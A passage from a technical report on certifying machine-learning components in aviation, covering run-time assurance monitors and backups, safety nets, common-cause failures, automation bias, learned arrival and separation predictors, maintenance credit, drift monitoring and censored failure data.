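These flights tested an automatic backup with a human pilot, whereas the dogfights tested learned agents with human backups. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines an automatic backup with a learned controller, but in simulation. A network trained by reinforcement learning flew a detailed model of the X-62A, and the backup steered the model away from another aircraft.

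### Safety nets

A safety net corrects a network's known errors without taking control away from it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Developers check the network against the trusted table at every grid point and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software looks for a stored correction at the nearest grid point and uses the network only if it finds none.

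| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections, calculated from these figures | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Stored corrections make even a poor network correct at every grid point, though a poorer network needs more of them. They also prevent one kind of feedback error. Both systems take their own previous advice as an input, but because every output matches the table, a mistake by the network can't affect the next decision.

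The guarantee covers only the grid points. If they were 100 feet apart, the software would round a height difference of 149 feet to 100 and one of 151 feet to 200, so its advice could change abruptly between 149 and 151 feet. The original tables avoid this by interpolating. The demonstration is also simplified. Full versions of ACAS X would have up to 10,000 times as many states, and HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

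Above all, a safety net needs a complete table of correct answers. Nobody has one for the airspeed estimator, and a window of 1,200 numbers has far too many possible combinations to list. A safety net therefore works well for a network that compresses a known table, but not for most sequence predictors.

### Errors that also blind the monitor

Where no such table exists, safety depends on how often the monitor misses an error. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of those errors. If the two fail independently, the rate of undetected dangerous errors is

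10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

This just meets the limit for a major failure condition. Now suppose that 5% of the errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor. Ice might distort the angle-of-attack readings that both of them use. The monitor misses all of those errors and 1% of the rest:

10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The rate is now six times the limit. A monitor that missed only 0.1% of the other errors would reduce it only to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Giving the monitor separate sensors would help much more than making it more accurate. If the backup also fails to recover the aircraft in 1% of the cases that the monitor catches, the total rises to about 7 × 10⁻⁵.

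The size of the shared part is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of real errors, engineers would need to observe about 300 errors, and the monitor would have to catch them all. At one error per 1,000 hours, that takes 300,000 flight hours, the same as demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour directly. Engineers could insert errors much faster in simulation, but they would choose which errors to insert and would leave out any shared cause they did not know about.

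Other industries have faced the problem of common-cause failure with conventional software. In nuclear plants, the main concern is that identical copies of a program share the same faults, and the established defence is to use different designs, according to a review of earlier work in *GURU* (2026). Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs showed that different designs reduce the risk but don't remove it. A learned controller and a conventional backup have less in common than two programs written to the same specification, but they may still share sensors, a power supply or a mistaken description of the aircraft.

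### Whether the learned part can stay uncertified

The strongest argument for run-time assurance is that it might prevent a learned component's unexpected behavior from affecting safety. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states that the learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture ensures they do not affect system safety. ASTM offers run-time assurance as an alternative to conventional development evidence. This would let a manufacturer use a function that lacks DO-178C records and update it without repeating the whole approval.

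The argument is reasonable where engineers can measure the danger directly, the backup is simple, and there is time to use it. An altitude floor in open airspace meets all three conditions. The monitor needs only altitude and vertical speed, and the same pull-up works whatever made the network descend.

The monitor, switch and backup, rather than the learned part, then have to meet the design assurance level (DAL) that the safety assessment requires. The learned part still has some requirements to meet. ARP4754A allows two independent items to share the protection against a catastrophic failure condition, but if one is at DAL A, the other normally has to be at DAL C or higher. ASTM also advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA research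 report from June 2026, assessed run-time assurance among other methods and concluded that safety-critical use of machine learning still needs significant advances in assurance frameworks and certification processes.

The learned part's quality matters partly because every switch to the backup carries some risk. Suppose one handover in 10,000 creates a dangerous situation, perhaps by surprising the crew. Needless switches once in 100 hours would then add 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour. Needless switches once an hour would add 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than all the errors that get past the monitor in the shared-cause example. An earlier threshold leaves more time to recover but causes more needless switches. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs would make poor triggers because they have high false-alarm rates.

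Frequent switching between the network and the backup, which ASTM calls chattering, is another problem. Designers can reduce it by returning control to the network only after the aircraft has been well inside its limits for some time. For a sequence predictor, the return is also risky, because after ten seconds of backup control the network's whole window consists of the backup's flying, which may not have been in its training data. Engineers therefore need to test the return to the network as well as the switch away from it.

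A backup system cannot recover an aircraft from every state. An aircraft that lands at 60 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs 600 metres to stop. If a learned braking controller does not brake until 500 metres of runway remain, the aircraft will run off the end at about 24 metres per second even if the backup works perfectly. The monitor would have to act before the remaining runway fell to 600 metres. On a wet runway it would have to act earlier still, and it would need an estimate of how slippery the surface is. If that estimate is also learned, the system again depends on an uncertified prediction.

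Other functions have no simple equivalent to fall back on. The crew would not need the airspeed estimator if the aircraft had a second trusted source of airspeed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a backup doesn't have to do the same job as the learned function, provided it can maintain or restore safety. Known pitch and thrust settings could keep the aircraft flying while the crew work out what is wrong. But the monitor must still detect that the estimate is wrong, and its physical checks are least reliable in ice.

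An obvious backup for a bearing predictor is to replace the bearing after a fixed number of hours. No monitor can detect that the predicted life is too long until the bearing wears out, so the only safe rule is to replace it at the fixed limit or at the predicted time, whichever comes first. The predictor could then remain largely unproven, but the airline could use it only to replace bearings before the fixed limit.

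## Predictions that people act on in air traffic control and maintenance

A person can guard against a wrong prediction, as an automatic monitor can. Air traffic controllers can disregard a predicted arrival time, and mechanics can inspect a bearing before replacing it. This suggests that a predictor needs less assurance when a person makes the decision, as the pilot does with Collins's suggested cruise levels.

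The argument's premises are that the person has information from outside the predictor, has enough time to use it, and habitually checks its predictions. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

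### Predicting aircraft paths

Controllers keep aircraft apart by minimum distances, typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in cruise. Their computers predict each aircraft's path to warn of conflicts, sequence arrivals and forecast traffic loads. The usual predictor is BADA, which describes the typical performance of each aircraft type. A particular aircraft may climb or descend quite differently, because the computer has no data on its weight or the speeds its crew have chosen.

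NATS, the main British air traffic service provider, and the Alan Turing Institute have tried to correct for this with flight data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator that keeps BADA's equations but adds learned corrections to thrust, drag and speed. On a week of real traffic from July 2019, the average airspeed error for descending Boeing 737-800s was 16.8 knots, compared with 23.0 for BADA alone. The average error in descent rate fell from 1,009 to 566 feet per minute.

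That is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes puts the predicted altitude more than 1,100 feet off. A conflict detector relying on this single path could miss a loss of vertical separation, so such tools add a safety margin around the prediction. The simulator can also generate a range of possible descents. Its range of times to the bottom of the descent differed from the real range by about 32 seconds on one statistical measure, but regulators have not yet set a threshold for such measures.

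*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) argues that the simulator is accurate enough for its purpose of training and testing AI agents. The argument includes physical limits, such as a minimum rate of climb or descent. Using the simulator's predictions to separate real aircraft would need further assurance.

Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, instead adjust the prediction during each flight. They describe a climb or descent by

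xₜ₊₁ = Φ_A xₜ + Φ_B

where x contains the altitude and true airspeed, and Φ_A and Φ_B together contain six numbers fitted to one past flight. For a new flight, the program starts with many such sets of numbers. It predicts the next radar reading with each set, gives more weight to the sets that came closest, and repeats this every six seconds. The resulting estimates of the time to the top of climb and the bottom of descent were 46% and 65% better than those of the best alternative tested.

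As with self-adjusting prediction intervals, approval could be difficult because the six numbers keep changing in service, which a regulator might count as learning.

### Predicting arrival times

EUROCONTROL has tested PETA, a set of learned models that predicts arrival times, in live operation. *Combining Machine Learning Models to Improve Estimated Time of Arrival Predictions* (Dalmau, Trzmiel and Kirby, 2025) describes how PETA combines three predictions. One model estimates the delay caused by the aircraft's previous flight. If traffic managers have also imposed a delay, a second model estimates its final length, and PETA takes the longer of the two. It uses that delay to predict the take-off time, then adds a third model's estimate of the time in the air. The models use current facts about a flight instead of a window of sensor readings. However, each predicted arrival is an input to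 the prediction for the aircraft's next flight, so errors can build up through the day.

In four months of test data, PETA was more accurate than EUROCONTROL's existing system in about two thirds of predictions. It was better by 14 minutes on average in those cases and worse by 7 minutes in the rest, an average gain of about 7 minutes overall. A live trial followed from July 2023 to February 2024. Of the six organisations that answered a survey, four had used PETA, and none had based an operational decision on it. The trial therefore provides good evidence of accuracy but very little evidence of how people would act on the predictions.

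The case for lighter assurance is strong here. PETA was most useful two to six hours before departure, which leaves plenty of time to correct errors. A bad estimate could leave a gate empty or send too many aircraft to an airport at once, but controllers would still separate those aircraft by radar.

### Predicting the gap on final approach

Every landing aircraft leaves turbulent air behind it, so controllers keep a minimum gap before the next one. A fixed distance takes longer to fly in a strong headwind, so the runway handles fewer landings. Time-based separation keeps the time between aircraft constant and shortens the distance in a headwind. A tool calculates the required distance for each pair of aircraft and marks it on the controller's screen.

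Tools for separating aircraft are already in use. CANSO's *NATS delivers on-time boost and carbon cuts with world-first at Heathrow* (2025) reports that NATS introduced time-based separation at Heathrow in 2015 and added separations for individual pairs of aircraft types in December 2024. Cappellazzo's *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions* also lists Amsterdam and Gatwick. These tools don't require machine learning. Cappellazzo presents learned calibration as an enhancement and names no airport that uses it.

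The calculation has to allow for compression, the shrinking of the gap when the leading aircraft slows down first. In Cappellazzo's illustration, the leader has slowed from 160 to 135 knots while the follower is still at 160, so the gap shrinks by about 0.6 nautical miles in 90 seconds. A tool that predicted only 0.3 miles of compression would leave the aircraft 0.3 miles too close, even if the controller placed the follower exactly on the tool's mark.

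EUROCONTROL's learned version, COAST, first predicts how long each aircraft will take to reach the runway from a given distance, as De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues explain in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*. A separate model then adds a buffer. If the airport accepts that 2% of pairs of aircraft may end up too close, the buffer is meant to be large enough in 98% of cases. De Petris and colleagues say that COAST and its separation tool can increase landings at busy airports by up to 5% in light winds, and by more in strong winds.

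Larger buffers between landings reduce the number of aircraft a runway can receive. The neural network in *Prediction of Arrival Runway Occupancy Time and Exit Taxiway Using ADS-B Trajectories* uses pieces of an aircraft's recent path to estimate how long it will occupy the runway. Its average error is 3.95 seconds, and its root-mean-square error is 5.01 seconds. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a buffer of about 10 seconds would keep underestimates to 2%. By Cappellazzo's figures, increasing the gap between landings from 90 to 100 seconds reduces the hourly rate from 40 landings to 36, which gives an airport a strong reason to want smaller buffers.

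COAST uses its learned models only where separate test data show that they meet the target. It checks this by airline, aircraft type, runway, wind and other features, and otherwise uses cautious values. For a rare aircraft type, it can assume the worst behaviour in the wake category. This backup is sensible because the evidence for the learned models is weakest in rare cases. Fifty landings with no short gaps would show only that the rate of short gaps is below about 6%, so showing that a 2% target is met would take roughly 150 such landings.

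The checks can still miss a bad combination, because COAST accepts a flight if its airline and its aircraft type each pass. In this invented example, one airline's jets of type B have short gaps on 20% of landings, and all other flights do on 1%:

| Group | Landings | Short gaps | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline, all types | 1,000 | 19.5 | 1.95% |
| Type B, all airlines | 2,000 | 29.5 | 1.5% |
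| The airline's type B jets | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Both larger groups pass, so COAST would use the learned models for the airline's type B jets. De Petris and colleagues acknowledge that treating the features as independent is usually unrealistic, but their example is a safe flight that COAST needlessly rejects. Checking every combination of features would solve the problem but leave fewer landings in each group.

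### Whether controllers would notice an error

A controller looking for conflicts between cruising aircraft has fairly independent information, because the radar shows both aircraft and the controller knows their cleared altitudes. On final approach, the radar shows whether the follower is behind the mark but not whether the mark is in the right place. The right place depends on the wind, both aircraft's speeds and the minimum separation for that pair, which is too much to work out mentally. De Petris and colleagues therefore say such a tool must be shown to be fully reliable.

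The controller may also have little time to act. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, get 15 nautical miles closer every minute. If they are 50 miles apart when the controller notices a missed conflict, they will reach the 5-mile limit in three minutes.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people check automated advice. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each judged 2,400 times whether aircraft would come too close. They worked either alone or with an automated aid that was right 90% of the time. In *Modelling Human Use of Automated Advice*, a model of such decisions reproduced the finding that people were more accurate when the advice was correct, and slower and less accurate when it was wrong. The modelling suggests that advice works by suppressing the opposite answer.

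An aid can raise controllers' average accuracy while increasing their errors in the dangerous cases, when its advice is wrong. Suppose controllers are right 85% of the time without help, and the aid gives wrong advice one time in ten. With the aid, they are right 95% of the time when its advice is correct and 70% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 92.5%, but when the advice is wrong they make twice as many errors as they would have made alone. Study participants who see wrong advice one time in ten also get regular practice in catching it, while a controller whose tool fails once in 100,000 uses gets almost none.

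The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls excessive reliance on automated systems "automation bias". In aviation, studies of older, non-AI systems found that users followed the systems' wrong advice and overlooked problems the systems had not flagged. In a data-labelling experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

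Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without the bias used experts on suitable tasks, and the other studies that did so had much weaker evidence of bias. This is encouraging for controllers, but according to the survey, most of the studies with automation bias involved predicting an outcome, which is harder than judging the present.

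Controllers can also be too sceptical. In one simulation, some of the advice replayed the controllers' own earlier solutions without their knowing it, and they rejected nearly a quarter of these. When people ignore a tool's good advice, any safety benefit would be smaller than the tool's accuracy suggests, although this does not make the tool dangerous in itself.

### Planning maintenance earlier

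Maintenance usually allows more time to act on a prediction than air traffic control does. The bearing estimator in the ForMuLA project, for example, was meant for planning work on the ground. But how much assurance the estimator needs depends on whether an airline uses the estimate to add maintenance work or to skip it.

Suppose the rules require an inspection every 2,000 flight hours, and a predictor estimates at 1,400 hours that a bearing has 200 hours left. The airline can replace that bearing early and keep the inspection for all the others. If the prediction was wrong, the airline has wasted a good bearing. If the predictor misses a worn bearing, the inspection is still due at 2,000 hours, just as it would be without the predictor.

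*Uncertainties and Risk Management for Certification of Machine Learning* (El Mir, 2022) reproduces an SAE assessment that rates the safety concern for predictive maintenance as "minimal". The assessment assumes that airlines still follow existing procedures and carry out all scheduled maintenance. A small risk remains because each unnecessary replacement is a chance to install a part incorrectly. Mechanics might also inspect less carefully if they know a computer has found nothing wrong.

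### Postponing or replacing an inspection

Using an estimate of a bearing's remaining life to postpone its inspection removes the independent check on that estimate. A warning prompts someone to inspect the bearing, but an estimate of 800 hours remaining does not. Human inspection therefore catches false alarms but misses overestimates of remaining life, which are the dangerous errors.

A mechanic who doubted a prediction of a landing gear's remaining life would have no easy way to check it. El Mir explains that manufacturers give landing gear a fixed safe life partly because its high-strength steel makes planned inspections for cracks difficult.

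Airlines also can't drop a required inspection on their own. Scheduled tasks come from a maintenance review board report, which regulators approve, and from the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, which are mandatory. An applicant can use a prediction in place of such a task only if the regulator grants maintenance credit, which means accepting the monitoring system as a full or partial substitute.

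Gros, Rolland and colleagues, in *Condition Based Maintenance (CBM) in the Digital Transformation Stream*, describe the obstacles from Airbus's point of view. They found authorities clearly reluctant to grant effective credit. There was no explicit process for assessing the risk of replacing an inspection with a prediction, and no agreed method for setting the design assurance level of the ground software. The existing levels were designed for onboard equipment, but the output of a program on an airline's server might determine whether anyone looks at a part for the next year.

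Gros and colleagues make a reasonable argument for changing inspection intervals. Conventional intervals include a margin of at least a factor of two on the worst case, so most inspections find nothing. Gros and colleagues propose starting with a longer interval and a fixed limit, at which the airline does the inspection regardless of the predictor's estimate. The limit must be early enough to find damage before it becomes unsafe.

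Suppose the limit is 3,500 hours, one bearing in 1,000 would become dangerous before then, and the predictor misses 5% of those. One bearing in 20,000 would then become dangerous without warning, a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Without a limit, every bearing would eventually wear out. If bearings last 10,000 hours on average, the same predictor would miss 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous bearings per flight hour, 350 times as many. Most of the safety comes from the limit, so the applicant needs strong evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure as well as for the predictor.

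### When a tool needs qualification

Qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for people to use its output without checking it. EASA's position, set out in a conference paper, is that AI tools used by approved organisations such as airlines and maintenance companies may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper contributes to international discussion and is not a rule.

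The table applies this position to the examples in this section.

| Use | Independent check before anyone relies on it | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time for assigning gates | None, but little effect on safety | Probably unnecessary |
| Marked gap on final approach | None in practice | Needed |
| Remaining life, used to replace parts early | The required inspection remains | Probably unnecessary |
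| Remaining life, used to postpone an inspection | None until the fixed limit | Needed |

The words "fully" and "independently" exclude some common kinds of checking. An engineer who reviews only one prediction in 20 has not fully verified the predictions. Even reviewing every prediction is not independent verification if the engineer relies on the same vibration data as the predictor, because a faulty sensor could make both wrong.

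Air traffic equipment needs its own approval. EASA's *ATM/ANS Equipment Attestation* describes three routes under European rules: certification by EASA, a declaration of design compliance and a statement of compliance. For the first two, the organisation that designs or produces the equipment also needs approval.

### Monitoring a predictor in service

A predictor can gradually lose accuracy without any change to its weights, for example when an airline adopts a faster approach speed or a supplier changes a bearing's lubricant. This is called drift, and it can be harder to notice than an abrupt change in the inputs. EASA suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will detect drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. De Petris and colleagues leave live monitoring out of their framework, so an airport using COAST would have to add it.

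To detect drift, engineers need to record the input, the prediction, the model version, what the person did and what happened afterwards. The person's action is easy to overlook, but it affects the outcome. If controllers distrust a tool and leave more space between aircraft than its marks indicate, the recorded gaps will look safe even when the marks are too close. Engineers can correct for this by calculating what the gap would have been if the controller had followed the mark exactly.

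A predictor's performance can fall for reasons other than drift. Dalmau and colleagues found that PETA's advantage over the existing system shrank in the later months of its trial because traffic managers were imposing fewer delays, which left less for PETA to improve. The decline had at first looked like a reason to retrain PETA.

The overall improvement from a model such as PETA depends on the mix of flights. Suppose, as an invented example, that PETA reduces the average error from 20 minutes to 12 on flights with imposed delays, and from 6 minutes to 5 on the rest. If half of all flights have imposed delays, the average error across all flights falls by 35%. If only a tenth do, it falls by 23%, although PETA's accuracy on each kind of flight is the same in both cases. Engineers should therefore track errors separately for each kind of flight.

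Rare conditions take much longer to monitor. Suppose the rate of short gaps doubles from 2% to 4%. At an airport with 500 landing pairs a day, the expected number of short gaps rises from 10 to 20 a day, which engineers would probably notice within days. For an aircraft type with five landings a day, it rises from three to six a month. Even if the rate were still 2%, about one month in 12 would have six or more by chance, so engineers would need several months of data to be reasonably sure that the rate had risen.

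### What to repeat after retraining

Retraining changes the errors that the rest of the system was designed around. COAST's buffers are fitted to the errors of one set of models, so engineers must refit them when those models change. They must then recheck which airlines, aircraft types and winds the models can handle, and finally validate the whole system on data not used in the earlier steps. De Petris and colleagues recommend four independent data sets for this, though their own landing and departure tools use three.

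This work has to be repeated for each airport, because EUROCONTROL builds separate models for each one from that airport's traffic and weather data. EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network* states in a slide on COAST that retraining at each airport "remains a constraint".

When engineers retrain one model in a predictor made of several, they should test the whole predictor again. Dalmau and colleagues say that PETA improves whenever one of its three models is retrained, with no other adjustments, but they also say that they have not measured how sensitive each model is to errors in its inputs. A retrained model could be more accurate on average yet make a new kind of error that the next model handles badly.

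A new version of a predictor with maintenance credit also needs new evidence that it does not miss worn parts. Engineers can get this evidence by running old sensor records through it, provided those records include parts that failed.

### Parts that leave before they fail

A successful predictor leaves engineers with fewer records of parts that ran to failure. If an airline removes a bearing at 900 hours because a model predicts failure at 1,000, the bearing might have lasted another 100 hours or another 1,000, so engineers can't tell whether the warning was correct.

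Statisticians call such a record censored. They can still use it, because they know that the part lasted at least until its removal. They choose the lifetime distribution that makes the following product as large as possible:

L = Π f(tᵢ) × Π S(cⱼ)

Here f(tᵢ) is the probability density of failure at time tᵢ for parts that failed, and S(cⱼ) is the probability of lasting beyond time cⱼ for parts removed while still working. This method assumes that parts were removed for reasons unrelated to how long they would have lasted. That is reasonable if an airline removed parts because it sold the aircraft, but false if it removed them because a predictor indicated wear.

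Suppose 50 of 100 bearings vibrate heavily and would fail at 1,000 hours, and the other 50 would fail at 2,000. A predictor recognises the vibration, and the airline removes those 50 bearings at 900 hours. The records then contain 50 working bearings removed at 900 hours and 50 failures at 2,000. An analysis that ignores the reason for removal would estimate that all 100 bearings could last 2,000 hours. A network retrained on these records could learn that heavy vibration is harmless, and the airline would then leave the next heavily vibrating bearings in service until they failed.

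Treating each removal as a failure causes the opposite error. The retrained network would predict failure at 900 hours, and an airline that kept its 100-hour margin would remove the next bearings at 800. After another retraining, it would remove them at 700, wasting more useful life each time.

Workshops can recover some of the missing information by taking removed bearings apart and measuring the wear. This can identify clear false alarms, but it does not show when a bearing would have failed. Gros and colleagues recommend running parts to failure on test benches that reproduce real operating conditions. An airline could also run its removed bearings to failure on such a bench. To show with 95% confidence that a predictor misses at most 5% of failures, engineers would need about 60 independent failures with no misses, and they might need a new set for a substantially changed bearing.

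Where a failure would be harmless, an airline could leave a random selection of suspect parts in service and record when they fail. It could do this with a cabin fan, but not with a bearing whose failure could stop an engine.
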